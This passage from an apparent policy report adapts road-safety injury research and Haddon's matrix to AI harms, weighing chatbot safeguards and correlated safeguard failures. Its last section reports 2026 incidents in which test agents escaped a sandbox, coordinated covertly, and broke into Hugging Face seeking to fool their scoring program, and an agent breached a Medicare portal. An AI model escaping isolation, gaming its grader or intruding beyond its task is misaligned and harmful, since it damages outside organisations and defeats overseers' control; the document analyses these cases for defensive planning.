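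Comparisons between countries suggest the same. *The relationship between income level and road traffic deaths* covers 22 wealthy countries and finds fewer road deaths where health spending rises and more where alcohol consumption does. A study of the 27 EU countries from 1999 to 2009 found that having more hospital beds per person contributed substantially to the fall in deaths. This kind of evidence is weaker than the hospital study because countries that spend more on health are likely to differ in other ways, such as how well they police their roads, and no statistical model accounts for all of these differences.

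Better medicine also makes it harder to tell how many lives each of the other measures saved. If hospitals improve in the same years that a country lowers its speed limits, a simple before-and-after comparison will count patients saved by surgeons as lives saved by the lower limits.

### Dividing one decline among many causes

Koornstra and colleagues tried to split the decline in deaths between 1980 and 2000 among its causes. They first estimated how many people would have died in 1980 if traffic had already been at its 2000 level. They assumed that car occupant deaths grow in proportion to traffic on motorways and more slowly on other roads, in proportion to traffic raised to the power 0.75. In Sweden, where car traffic grew from 51 to 69 billion kilometers, this added 141 expected deaths among car occupants. Extra motorcycling added another 28. Actual deaths fell by 257, from 848 to 591,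 so the total number of deaths avoided was 257 + 141 + 28, or 426.

They then subtracted what they could estimate separately and put the remainder under "other measures". The table restates their figures in lives and gives each one's share of the national total.

| Source of the saving | Sweden | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer vehicles | 88 (21%) | 650 (21%) | 235 (16%) |
| Seat belt use | 90 (21%) | 550 (18%) | 165 (11%) |
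| Drink-driving policy | 28 (7%) | 500 (16%) | 280 (19%) |
| Local road engineering | 15 (4%) | 300 (10%) | 75 (5%) |
| Other measures, for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | 164 (38%) | 914 (29%) | 469 (32%) |
| Other measures, for car occupants | 41 (10%) | 210 (7%) | 261 (18%) |
| Total | 426 | 3,124 | 1,485 |

Vehicles, belts and drink-driving policy together account for about half of the saving in each country. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had detailed vehicle data only for Britain. They scaled the British estimate for Sweden, reducing it somewhat because Swedish cars were already safer in 1980, and used a rough average of the two for the Netherlands. The belt estimate also uses a relationship measured in Britain, where front-seat belt use rose from 40% to 95% in 1983.

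The two "other" rows are what was left over, and they make up between 36% and 49% of the total. They include motorways, education, emergency care and anything else the researchers didn't model.

Some of the British improvement isn't in the table. People in Britain walked, cycled and rode motorcycles less in 2000 than in 1980, and the researchers estimate that this meant 698 fewer deaths. They rightly kept this separate from the effect of safety measures, since a street can also have a good safety record because parents no longer let their children walk to school.

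### The dispute over priorities

Leonard Evans, a physicist who spent decades at General Motors and worked on the study of traffic convictions, thinks the United States spent those years on the wrong things. His *Traffic Fatality Reductions* (2014) compares 26 countries by their deaths in a given year as a percentage of deaths in their worst year. In both the United States and the Netherlands, deaths peaked in 1972. By 2011, they had fallen by 41% in the United States and by 81% in the Netherlands. If the American decline had matched the Dutch one, about 22,000 fewer people would have died in 2011. All 25 other countries had larger declines than the United States.

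The measure needs no traffic data, which many countries estimate badly, but it ignores increases in driving. Evans checked this using deaths per billion kilometers. Between 1970 and 2011, the American rate fell from 29.64 to 6.83 and the British rate from 34.89 to 3.30. At the British rate, about 15,600 Americans would have died in 2011 instead of 32,367. This correction narrows the gap slightly, but it remains very large.

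Other studies also found that traffic deaths fell more slowly in the United States than in other rich countries. *US falls behind other nations in reducing traffic fatalities and injuries* (2010), an article about a National Research Council report, gives declines in deaths between 1995 and 2009 of 52% in France, 38% in the United Kingdom and about 19% in the United States. Sauber-Schatz, Ederer and colleagues, in *Vital Signs*, calculated that deaths per head fell by 31% in the United States between 2000 and 2013 and by an average of 56% in 19 other rich countries. Other countries catching up could explain part of this gap, since the United States had the fewest deaths per vehicle of any of Evans's countries in the early 1970s, but not why 18 of them had overtaken it by 2011.

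Evans criticizes what he calls an "obsessive focus on vehicles". In a letter replying to other researchers, he argued that the only way to cut deaths substantially is to reduce the number of crashes, which for him means changing how people drive, above all how fast. He also doubts that regulation did much. Evans (2004) noted in *Evans Responds* that the death rate per mile fell by 72% between 1966 and 2001, the era of safety standards, compared with 75% between 1921 and 1956, before there were any.

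Leon Robertson, an injury epidemiologist who taught at Yale and Harvard, takes nearly the opposite view. In an exchange of letters, Robertson and Evans (2005) argued over whether differences between countries prove anything about policy. Robertson wrote that an epidemiology student would fail for drawing conclusions from such differences without testing other factors that might explain them.

Robertson (2018), in *Road death trend in the United States*, used the factors that predicted road deaths in 1961, such as climate, the age of the population and the mix of vehicles, to project how many people would have died in each later year without preventive efforts. He concluded that vehicle standards, state laws and other measures averted 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015.

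That is hard to believe. About 2.1 million people died on US roads in those years, so Robertson's projection implies that nearly 8 million would otherwise have died, or around 165,000 a year. Simons and colleagues estimated that vehicle technology saved 860,000 lives over a slightly longer period, about a seventh of Robertson's total. *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* (Jensen, 2018) reports that Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which supports strong regulation, considered Robertson's estimate far too high because it rests on too many assumptions over too long a period. Robertson's model, like Kahane's, assumes that people would have tolerated so many deaths.

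*Declining Death Rates Due to Safer Vehicles* (2006) provides a better test. It first examined car models whose design had not changed and found that their death rate rose by 1% to 5% a year over their first seven years on the road. It then followed the same vehicles over time and removed this aging effect to isolate how the danger of driving was changing, apart from any improvement in design. On this evidence, US death rates would have stopped falling in the early 1990s and then started to rise if carmakers had not kept improving their vehicles.

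Safer vehicles brought deaths down, as Robertson would expect, while the rest of American road safety had stalled, as Evans complains. The two are partly answering different questions, since Robertson asks why American deaths fell and Evans asks why they fell less than elsewhere. Safer cars also reached Britain and the Netherlands, so they can explain much of the decline in all these countries but little of the difference between them. Evans seems right about the gap, but the evidence on belts and crashworthiness is strongly against his view that making crashes more survivable achieves little.

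Learning from the more successful countries is also harder than Evans suggests. The National Academies' *Achieving Traffic Safety Goals in the United States*, the source of the 2010 findings, acknowledges that in most cases its committee could not fully verify what those countries' safety agencies claimed for their programs.

Recent American figures show how much behavior still matters. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) lists 36,355 deaths in 2019 and 43,230 in 2021, a rise of 19%. The way people drove, or the mix of people driving, must have changed, because cars did not become less safe during the pandemic. Deaths have fallen since, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates that 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. In 2019 the United States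 had more than twice the European Union's death rate, with 11.0 road deaths per 100,000 people compared with 5.1, according to the International Transport Forum (ITF).

The World Health Organization estimated 1.19 million road deaths worldwide in 2021, more than nine in ten of them in low- and middle-income countries. But nearly all the research above comes from rich countries, where most road users are in cars.

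### Risk compensation and anti-lock brakes

The most serious objection to vehicle safety standards came from the economist Sam Peltzman in 1975. He argued that drivers who feel safer will accept a little more danger to get there sooner, an effect called *risk compensation*. Engineering studies at the time implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the federal standards. Peltzman projected deaths from the years before the standards and found that the actual totals were no lower than his projection. His figures over time suggested that the standards had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal crashes.

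Robertson replied in 1977 that Peltzman's data included vehicles to which the standards didn't apply, such as motorcycles, which were becoming much more popular. Later research has mostly found small effects or none. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for example, used differences in when states passed seat-belt laws to study the effects of belt use. They found that higher belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, though by less than the government had claimed. If belted drivers had become much more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in deaths among people outside cars.

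Anti-lock brakes are the best-known case in the theory's favor. They keep the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. Early research, using data up to 1995, found that cars with these brakes were 24% more likely to be in a crash fatal to their own occupants. It also found fewer crashes that killed people outside the car, and no significant change overall. When Farmer repeated the analysis with crashes from 1996 to 1998, the benefit to other people remained, but the extra danger to the cars' own occupants had disappeared.

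No one knows exactly why. Drivers may have learned to press the pedal firmly instead of pumping it, as older brakes had required. A longer NHTSA evaluation in 2009 found almost no net effect on fatal crashes, because more cars ran off the road while fewer hit pedestrians or collided on wet roads. Nonfatal crashes fell by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks. The alarming early result was partly temporary, but the brakes still saved few lives despite working very well on test tracks.

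In a 2000 review of this research, James Hedlund suggested that people compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, when it affects how they drive, and when they have both a reason and the freedom to change their behavior. Better brakes can meet all of these conditions, but padding behind a dashboard does not, since drivers don't feel it. Electronic stability control activates only when a car is about to skid, so it gives ordinary drivers little to exploit. In Jensen's article, Robertson says it reduces deaths in vehicles that have it by 42%.

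### The Safe System approach

Some countries stopped treating driver and vehicle measures as alternatives. The Netherlands adopted Sustainable Safety in the 1990s, and Sweden adopted Vision Zero in 1997. Both policies are versions of what planners now call the *Safe System* approach, which the US Department of Transportation adopted in 2022. Because people will always make mistakes and their bodies can absorb only so much energy, the approach requires road designers to make sure that an ordinary mistake does not kill anyone.

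In practice this ties speed limits to the worst crash a road allows. The limit should be about 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians, about 50 where one car can hit another in the side, and about 70 where cars can meet head-on. Roads with higher limits need a barrier between opposing traffic. Sweden put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads and added an overtaking lane that alternates between directions, and deaths on those roads fell by roughly three-quarters.

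This approach is close to Haddon's energy account, with a target added. The evidence for individual parts, such as barriers and roundabouts, is good, but it is harder to show that the whole approach works better than others. From 2002 to 2011, by the counts in Evans's paper, deaths fell by 40% in Sweden and 25% in the United States. Spain relied heavily on enforcement in those years, including a points-based license from 2006, and its deaths fell by 61%. But Spain started from a worse position, and recessions also reduce road deaths.

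### What a planner can take from the roads

The evidence is strongest for passive measures. Many separate evaluations of vehicles and of road designs such as motorways and roundabouts support them, and they protect careless people as well as careful ones. The exceptions are measures that users can feel and exploit, such as anti-lock brakes.

The evidence that laws can raise uptake is nearly as good for seat belts, because use jumped soon after the laws changed in both Britain and the United States. That evidence doesn't apply to every law. Police can see a belt from outside the car, and researchers already knew that wearing one prevents a large share of deaths. A law requiring chatbots to alert parents has neither advantage, because compliance is harder to see and nobody has measured how much harm an alert prevents when a parent receives it.

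The quantitative evidence is weakest for dependence between cells. Researchers can describe how seat belts needed laws, or how driver behavior changed the benefit of anti-lock brakes, but the SUNflower method estimates the effect of each cause largely separately and adds the results. Still, a planner should probably find out what a measure in one cell requires of the people and institutions in the others before relying on it.

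## Choosing among countermeasures

The chatbot matrix has about thirty entries, and no company or legislature can work on all of them at once. The matrix doesn't rank them, and Haddon left the choice to the planner's judgment. Planners can make that judgment more systematic by weighting a set of criteria in advance and using simple arithmetic to estimate how much several measures achieve together.

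### Runyan's third dimension

In 1998 the injury researcher Carol Runyan proposed adding a third dimension to the matrix: the values a community uses to judge its options. She suggested seven criteria as a starting point and expected planners to adapt the list to the problem.

*Effectiveness* is how well a measure works when people apply it. If a measure is untried, a planner can judge it from similar ones, for example by using earlier campaigns for bicycle helmets to judge a publicity campaign for smoke detectors. *Cost* includes who pays (the injured, taxpayers or manufacturers) and what it would cost to do nothing. A measure can increase *freedom* for some people and reduce it for others. A law that lets people carry concealed guns gives them more freedom and takes some from people who want to avoid armed strangers. Runyan thought there was no adequate way to measure freedom, so planners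 mostly rely on personal judgment and opinion surveys.

*Equity* has two meanings. Horizontal equity means treating everyone the same, as a rule requiring childproof containers does. Vertical equity means giving more to people who start with less, as when a city hands out free smoke detectors in poor neighborhoods. *Stigma* is the harm of singling people out, such as by making children declare that their families are poor to get a free bicycle helmet. The *preferences* of the people affected matter because they may not comply with a measure they dislike.

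The last criterion, *feasibility*, covers whether the technology exists, whether the countermeasure is politically possible, and whether the responsible organization has the money and staff. Runyan wanted planners to consider it last, because a group that starts with feasibility rejects good ideas too early. Feasibility can also change. For example, childcare providers may resist safer playgrounds until parents demand them.

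The group picks its criteria and decides how much each one counts before it brainstorms any measures. This order makes it harder to adjust the weights later to favor a measure that someone already wanted. The group then collects evidence and scores each option on each criterion. In the simplest version, the planner multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results for each option. Runyan also advised keeping a record of the reasoning, so that the group can explain its choice and revisit it when the evidence changes.

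Her example is a community where many people die in fires started by cigarettes. One option is for firefighters to install free smoke detectors, bought with public money, in homes where residents prove their low income with tax records. The other is to require manufacturers to make cigarettes that go out by themselves.

To judge effectiveness, the planners need to know how many fatal fires start with cigarettes, how much a working detector helps, and how many detectors still worked some time after other cities installed them. The detector program costs taxpayers money for equipment and labor, while the cigarette rule costs money to develop and enforce. The detector program stigmatizes people by making them prove they are poor, and the cigarette rule restricts manufacturers. Comparing the two is also awkward because a city can run the detector program but probably needs a higher level of government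 for the cigarette rule.

Runyan did not choose a best option, since the choice depends on local figures and weights. Detectors help in fires of every kind, but someone has to maintain them. The cigarette rule covers only one cause of fire, but it reaches every smoker's home without any effort from residents, so Haddon would probably have favored it. A planner who started with feasibility in 1998 might have dropped the rule, because no state then required such cigarettes. New York began requiring them in 2004, and all the other states followed within a decade.

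### The arithmetic of layers

Scoring measures one at a time does not tell a planner how much harm will remain once several of them are in place. If the measures work independently, the formula is:

remaining harm = starting harm × (1 − uptake₁ × effectiveness₁) × (1 − uptake₂ × effectiveness₂) × …

Each layer of protection has one bracket. Uptake is the share of cases in which the measure is present and used, and effectiveness is the share of harm it prevents in those cases. A measure that prevents 80% of harm when used, but is used in only a quarter of cases, has a bracket of 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8, so 80% of the harm gets past it.

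Kahane's example of the steering column, seat belt and air bag provides a first check of the formula. All three are present and used, so uptake is 1 for each, and the formula gives 1,000 × 0.879 × 0.58 × 0.747, or 381 deaths. This matches Kahane's figure but doesn't test independence, because NHTSA measured each technology in cars that already had the earlier ones, so the percentages already account for any overlap.

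Testing whether two countermeasures overlap requires measuring the effect of one both with and without the other. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Systems and Their Use* (1999) gives both figures for air bags in all types of crash. Air bags reduced the risk of death by 14% for unbelted drivers but only 9% for belted ones. Belts alone reduced it by 45%. Multiplying the remaining risks using the 14% figure (0.55 × 0.86) predicts that belts and air bags together prevent 52.7% of deaths, while the correct 9% figure for belted drivers gives 50%. The difference is 27 lives per 1,000 potential deaths. This error is small, but adding 45% and 14% to get 59% would be much further off.

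Uptake can make a much bigger difference than overlap. NHTSA estimated that 14% of drivers wore seat belts in 1983 and 69% at the end of 1997. With effectiveness held at 45%, the formula gives a 6% reduction in deaths at the 1983 rate and 31% at the 1997 rate. Both reductions are probably too high, because the drivers most likely to crash are the least likely to buckle up. The relevant uptake is the share of dangerous cases in which the measure is used, which can be well below its share of all cases.

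Uptake is also a problem when the same people skip several measures. Suppose half of families use each of two active measures, and each measure prevents 80% of harm where they use it (both numbers are invented). If the choices are unrelated, 0.6 × 0.6, or 36% of the harm, remains. If the same careful families use both and the rest use neither, 52% remains. The measures work equally well in both cases, but in the second they protect only the careful families, who need them least.

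### What a common cause does

The formula is more seriously wrong when one cause defeats several layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful replies. If they fail independently, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses come from one shared cause, such as a kind of wording that neither detects. Both safeguards miss the 5% of harmful replies where that cause is present. Each also misses another 5% of all harmful replies, which is about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. If these other misses are independent, both safeguards miss the same reply in 0.053 × 0.053 × 95%, or about 0.3% of all cases. In total, about 5.3% of harmful replies get through, more than five times the figure for fully independent safeguards, although each safeguard still misses only 10% on its own.

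Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness as the first two lowers the combined miss rate only from 5.3% to 5.0%, and further copies cannot bring it below 5%. Adding one that misses half of everything, but for reasons unrelated to the other two, lowers it to 2.6%. A planner who ranked safeguards by their individual miss rates would choose the first option, even though the second reduces the combined rate more.

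Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, and in one case in ten if their failures always coincide. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different conditions from those already in use over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

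### Why AI safeguards may fail together

A chatbot company might train its model to reply safely, run a second model to detect signs of risk, and use a third to check the replies. These three layers may have the same blind spots if the company builds them from the same base model or trains them on the same examples. Safeguards from different companies may also share blind spots, because companies train them on much the same public internet data with similar methods.

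Recent studies have found that models' errors do overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, then, their errors will be rarer but more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found overlap in forecasting, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

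One way to express the loss is to calculate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, that number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

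Extra layers can still help when their failures are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Independent versions would have averaged fewer than one failure per million cases, but a two-thirds cut is worth having. In a similar study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independence would allow, and under 30% when one model had written all the versions.

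Using different models helps, but only partly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models that seemed to produce text in different ways. Answering by majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

These experiments used exam questions, forecasts and code, and a filter applied to conversations about suicide may behave differently. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Ash has two layers, the chatbot model itself and a separate classifier that detects risk. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicide or self-harm risk that the classifier had missed.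 The chatbot model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish independence, which would require comparing the model's failure rate in those 80 conversations with its rate in the ones the classifier caught. The researchers also used a language model to find the missed conversations, and wording that confuses language models in general could get past all three systems. To check, they had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved risk. The language model had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. Six cases are too few to rule out a shared blind spot, and offering a hotline number may not prevent harm.

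Safeguards can fail together because they rely on the same information about the user, as well as because they share a model. Under Adam's Law, a child's time limits, restricted notifications and parent alerts all depend on the company knowing that the user is a child. If an age check misclassifies 10% of children as adults, those children lose all of these protections at once. A better age check would help them, as would a safeguard that also covers adults, but another protection that applies only to users identified as children would not.

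The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats layered protection as a core principle of risk management, but warns that technical safeguards vary in how effective they are and how well they have been proven in real use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much protection each layer adds. Nobody can yet estimate this for most chatbot safeguards, because it requires knowing both what share of harmful cases a safeguard misses and how often the other safeguards miss the same cases.

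Until someone has those numbers, planners can at least ask what single event would defeat two of their layers. Dung and Mai did this for seven techniques for training AI systems to behave safely. The three that are easiest to add to today's models shared almost all the weaknesses Dung and Mai considered. Their analysis is theoretical and they call it exploratory, but the exercise takes little effort. For the chatbot, it favors mixing safeguards that work in different ways. A session limit, for example, works regardless of what the user wrote, and keeping the means of suicide out of reach works even if all the software fails.

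### Scoring four chatbot measures

For example, a state official could use Runyan's method to choose among four measures to protect users under 18. One is a detection layer that spots risk and then instructs the chatbot how to reply. The others are a ban on companion bots for minors, alerts to parents, and school lessons about chatbots.

Only the detection layer has a usable estimate of effectiveness. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested such a layer, built by the health company Sword Health, on simulated conversations about harming oneself or others. Psychologists who did not know about the two conditions judged the replies. With one of OpenAI's models, the layer raised the estimated share of proper responses from 62.9% to 88.5%. Improper responses fell from 37.1% to 11.5%, an effectiveness of 69%. The same calculation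 gives 83% for a weaker open model, Qwen3.5-27B, so a layer's effectiveness depends partly on the model it is added to. The estimates are also uncertain, with a range of 28% to 86% for OpenAI's model without the layer.

The table uses the 69% and treats an improper response as harm, which is itself an assumption. Every other number is an assumption too.

| Measure | Uptake | Effectiveness | Harm prevented if used alone |
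|---|---|---|---|
| Detection layer | 90% (assumed) | 69% (simulated conversations) | 62% |
| Companion-bot ban for minors | 50% (assumed) | 80% (assumed) | 40% |
| Parent alerts | 20% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 10% |
| School lessons | 80% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 4% |

Uptake of the ban is low because some teenagers would get around an age check or use a general chatbot the same way. Uptake of alerts requires that accounts are linked, the alert arrives, and a parent responds.

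The next scores run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a 5 for cost means very cheap. The effectiveness scores follow from the table above, and the rest are assumptions that a real group would have to debate.

| Criterion | Detection layer | Companion-bot ban | Parent alerts | School lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Freedom | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
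| Equity | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Stigma | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Preferences | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The detection layer scores poorly on stigma because it examines everyone's conversations for signs of a mental-health crisis and will sometimes flag people wrongly. The ban restricts freedom the most but doesn't single out any child. Alerts score poorly on equity because they depend on the child having a parent who is safe to tell and able to help.

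The totals below are weighted averages of the scores under three sets of weights.

| Weights | Detection layer | Companion-bot ban | Parent alerts | School lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness 50%, all others 10% | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Effectiveness 30%, equity and stigma 20% each, all others 10% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| All six equal | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

A different countermeasure ranks first under each set of weights. This can be useful, because people who disagree about companion bots often disagree about how much freedom or stigma should count, and filling in the table requires them to state those weights.

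A worse problem with equal weights is that they rank school lessons first, although the lessons prevent only 4% of the harm. Five of the six criteria concern cost and acceptability, and a measure that does almost nothing will usually meet little opposition. The simplest remedy is to set a minimum for effectiveness, say 10%, and drop any measure below it before adding up the scores.

The ranking also depends on the detection layer's effectiveness, the only number that has a source. If the layer worked half as well with real teenagers as in simulated conversations, it would prevent about 31% of the harm and its effectiveness score would fall to 4. The ban would then score higher even under the first set of weights, 3.6 to 3.4. So the official should probably find out how the layer performs in real use before arguing much about the weights.

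Feasibility comes last. The detection layer is practical for a large company, though perhaps expensive for a small one. The ban is harder because companion bots are difficult to tell apart from general chatbots. An official who had considered feasibility first might have discarded the ban without learning that it is competitive with the detection layer. After seeing the scores, the official could look for a more practical version, such as removing companion features for minors, as New York is about to do.

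The official can also combine measures, and the layer formula is more useful than the ranking for choosing a combination. If the detection layer and the ban were independent, together they would leave 0.38 × 0.6, or about 23%, of the harm. Adding parent alerts would prevent only another 2% of the original harm, compared with 10% if used alone, because a measure's value depends on what is already in place.

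But the detection layer and the ban probably aren't independent. A teenager who gets around the ban may do it with an obscure app or a downloaded model that has no detection layer. If the 10% of teenagers whom the layer doesn't reach all evade the ban as well, about 26% of the harm would remain, and nearly two-fifths of that would fall on this 10%. No further work on the app or the ban would help them, so the official might fund a low-ranked measure that doesn't depend on which chatbot they use, such as help from a school counselor.

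### Harm reduction as a policy stance

Choosing a countermeasure also means choosing how to get companies to adopt it, and people who agree on the measure may still disagree about whether it should be law. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, argue that the public-health idea of harm reduction can help with this choice. They use the term to mean that a practical measure that does some good may be better than an ideal one that runs into obstacles.

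Wagner and colleagues apply this to the choice between traditional regulation, which has penalties but changes slowly, and *soft law*, often voluntary standards that an industry can revise quickly but few bodies can enforce. Legislators have trouble even defining AI, because a narrow definition soon goes out of date and a broad one leaves companies unsure what it covers. They therefore suggest starting with soft law and then tying it to hard law, for example by treating a company as compliant with a regulation if it meets an up-to-date voluntary standard. US regulators already do something similar with hospitals, relying partly on accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private body.

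Oregon's chatbot law has a version of this, because clinicians can update the best practices it relies on without a new statute. Legislatures have also moved faster than the argument implies, as the twelve state chatbot laws show.

The history of road safety gives the proposal mixed support. Carmakers added many life-saving features voluntarily, but most people did not wear seat belts until states required it, which suggests not waiting too long to add hard law.

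The value of voluntary standards also depends on who writes them. Wagner and colleagues cite a review of 638 soft-law frameworks for AI that identified 78 themes. Only five concerned health, and none focused on public health. A chatbot standard written without clinicians could be quick to update and still be wrong about what helps a suicidal teenager.

Harm reduction can also favor one side of a dispute. It suits an activity that will continue anyway, but supporters and opponents of a ban on companion bots for children disagree about whether children should have them at all. An official who begins by asking how to make those bots safer has already sided with the ban's opponents.

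## A second example: AI agents that break into computer systems

The people a chatbot harms are usually its users, but an AI agent that breaks into computers can harm an organization that has never used it. The agent may break in unasked while working on another task, or a person may direct it to attack. Both happened in 2026. Putting both cases in a single matrix shows how far the same countermeasures work against each. Like the chatbot matrix, this one is a proposal.

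### Two break-ins that nobody ordered

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into it during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to find out the most the models could do. It relied instead on isolating each agent from the others and from the internet in a closed environment called a sandbox. But the agents could all reach the same internal service that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and get online.

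METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their task. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and an outside researcher to OpenAI's offices for six days. The counts are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

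Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face concluded from its own investigation that they were looking for the answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Either way, the broken tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

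The agents controlled parts of Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. They copied private code and read five datasets, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers the public. The damage could have been much worse. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to its cloud systems, they ran it only as a simulation. The agents did this without any safeguard forcing them to.

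The second break-in came to light later, although it happened first. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have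 been compromised.

### The event and the columns

The event could be the agent's escape from its sandbox, the break-in, or the theft of data. The break-in fits best because it happens in both versions of the example and is when the damaging agent reaches the host. The escape happens only in the version where the AI agent acts unasked, since a criminal's agent has no sandbox to leave. Theft happens late, and sometimes not at all.

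The event is therefore the period in which an intruder can act inside a system without its owner's permission. It ends when someone shuts the intruder out. The event in a car crash takes less than a tenth of a second, which is too short for anyone to intervene, but the one at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Security staff can intervene during a break-in, so a measure such as cutting off the intruder's access belongs in the event row, even though it resembles the rescue that follows a crash.

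The host is the organization that owns the system. OpenAI was a host too, because its agents took control of parts of its own research systems before and after they attacked Hugging Face. People whose records an organization holds can also be harmed, so a planner protecting a hospital would probably add a column for patients.

The damaging agent is the AI system's output, in this case the commands that reach the host's systems. The number of commands is a poor measure of the dose. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, but Fortune reports that most failed. A command does harm when it runs with enough access, which the host partly controls. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a configuration mistake had given one shared account far more access than it should have had, which turned a limited break-in into a serious one.

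As with the chatbot, the vehicle splits into the model and the system around it. For an agent, that system includes the sandbox, permissions, tools and monitoring, and in the directed version it also includes the rules on who may use the model. The person behind the attack is like a reckless driver who injures someone else, and doesn't need a separate column. Measures that keep that person away from a capable model go under the system, and criminal law goes under the social environment.

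The physical environment hardly matters here, so the fourth column covers only the digital environment between the AI and the host, which includes software that many organizations share and passwords that people have left on public web pages.

### One matrix for both versions

In the table, measures marked "unasked" apply only when the AI breaks in without instructions to attack, those marked "directed" apply only when a person directs the break-in, and those marked "both" apply in either case.

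| Phase | Host | Vehicle: model | Vehicle: system around the model | Digital environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | **Both:** installing fixes quickly; fewer systems open to the internet; accounts with only the access they need | **Unasked:** training that doesn't reward shortcuts; removing impossible tasks. **Directed:** training to refuse requests for attacks | **Unasked:** isolation; few permissions; shorter runs. **Directed:** identity checks on customers; filters on hacking requests; action against illegal resellers | **Both:** finding and fixing flaws in shared software; removing exposed passwords from public pages | **Unasked:** rules for testing dangerous models. **Directed:** laws against hacking |
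| Event | **Both:** detection, with staff on call at all hours; barriers between internal systems; decoy accounts; cutting off the intruder | **Unasked:** staying within the task. **Directed:** refusing partway through an attack | **Unasked:** monitoring the agents; automatic shutdown. **Directed:** suspending the customer's account | **Both:** other online services blocking the intruder | **Both:** emergency contacts between companies and agencies |
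| Post-event | **Both:** changing stolen passwords; rebuilding machines; finding out what the intruder reached | **Unasked:** withdrawing or retraining the model. **Directed:** correcting what it failed to refuse | **Unasked:** searching old logs for other break-ins; repairing the isolation before restarting. **Directed:** banning the customer; keeping records for police | **Both:** fixing the flaw for everyone else who uses the software | **Both:** notifying those affected; independent investigation. **Unasked:** lawsuits against the developer. **Directed:** prosecuting the attacker |

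The two versions share every measure in the host and digital environment columns but none in the two vehicle columns. Either kind of intruder can use an exposed password, but a developer can sandbox only its own agents, and identity checks on customers don't affect agents that the developer runs itself.

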